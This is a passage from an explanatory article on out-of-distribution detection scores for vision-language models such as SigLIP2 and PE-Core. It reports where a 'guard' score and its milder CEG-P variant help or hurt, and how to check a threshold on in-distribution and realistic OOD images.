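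In a fairer test, the design was fixed before it was tried on SigLIP2 and PE-Core. Guarded MCM improved by an average of 14.3 points on SigLIP2 and 8.6 points on PE-Core, but it got worse on five of the ten model-and-task combinations. For max-logit on SigLIP2, even the average worsened, from 28.8% to 30.3%.

The larger test covered 135 combinations of nine models, three base scores and five tasks. The guard improved 76 combinations, left four almost unchanged and worsened 55, one of them by 16.0 points. Max-logit's average over the three SigLIP2 models rose from 32.3% to 33.9%. When a base score already works well, a less informative level or sharpness value can make the detector reject good ID images, and the threshold has to drop to compensate.

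A milder version, CEG-P, gives the minimum only a third of the weight:

CEG-P = ⅔ U_base + ⅓ min(U_base, U_level, U_sharp)

The milder version improved 110 of the 135 combinations and worsened 14, by at most 1.0 point. Its average gain was also smaller, at 1.5 points compared with 5.7 for the full guard. The street scene shows why, since its CEG-P score is 0.43 and the milder version would probably accept it. De la Jara and colleagues chose the weight after seeing where the full guard failed, and they describe these results as development evidence.

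### Checking a score before use

A user needs only unlabelled ID images to set a threshold and then check, on separate ID images, how many the detector accepts and which it rejects. If the rejected images mostly contain several objects, using patches may help. If they have nearly equal cosines for two or more classes, MSP or LogitGap with a small N is risky. With labels for a few hundred images, the user can also measure how often accepted images receive the correct class.

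None of these checks measures how many OOD images a score will accept. On satellite images, for example, De la Jara and colleagues found that MCM accepted almost all the OOD images and energy accepted only about a sixth, although both accepted 95% of the ID images. This difference depends on the OOD images' scores, so the ID scores alone could not have revealed it. Artificial examples like those used for LogitGap help only if they resemble the images the detector will receive.

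The guard has the same limitation, since it cannot reject an OOD image whose base score, level and sharpness are all normal. With DomainNet photographs as ID data and iNaturalist as OOD data, CEG-P raised MCM's error rate by 2 to 3 points on all three models in the main audit. Some of the iNaturalist images counted as errors may belong to ID classes, because the two datasets' classes overlap, but calibration on ID images could not have predicted the increase.

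Testing a detector on even 100 realistic OOD images is enough to reveal a failure like MCM's on satellite images, but not to separate two scores that differ by a few points. If the detector accepts 10 of the images, its true acceptance rate is probably between about 5% and 18%. If it accepts none, the rate could still be as high as 3% or 4%. Anyone who uses these images to choose between scores needs a fresh set to estimate the chosen score's error rate. De la Jara and colleagues recommend repeating the check whenever the ID images or the model change.
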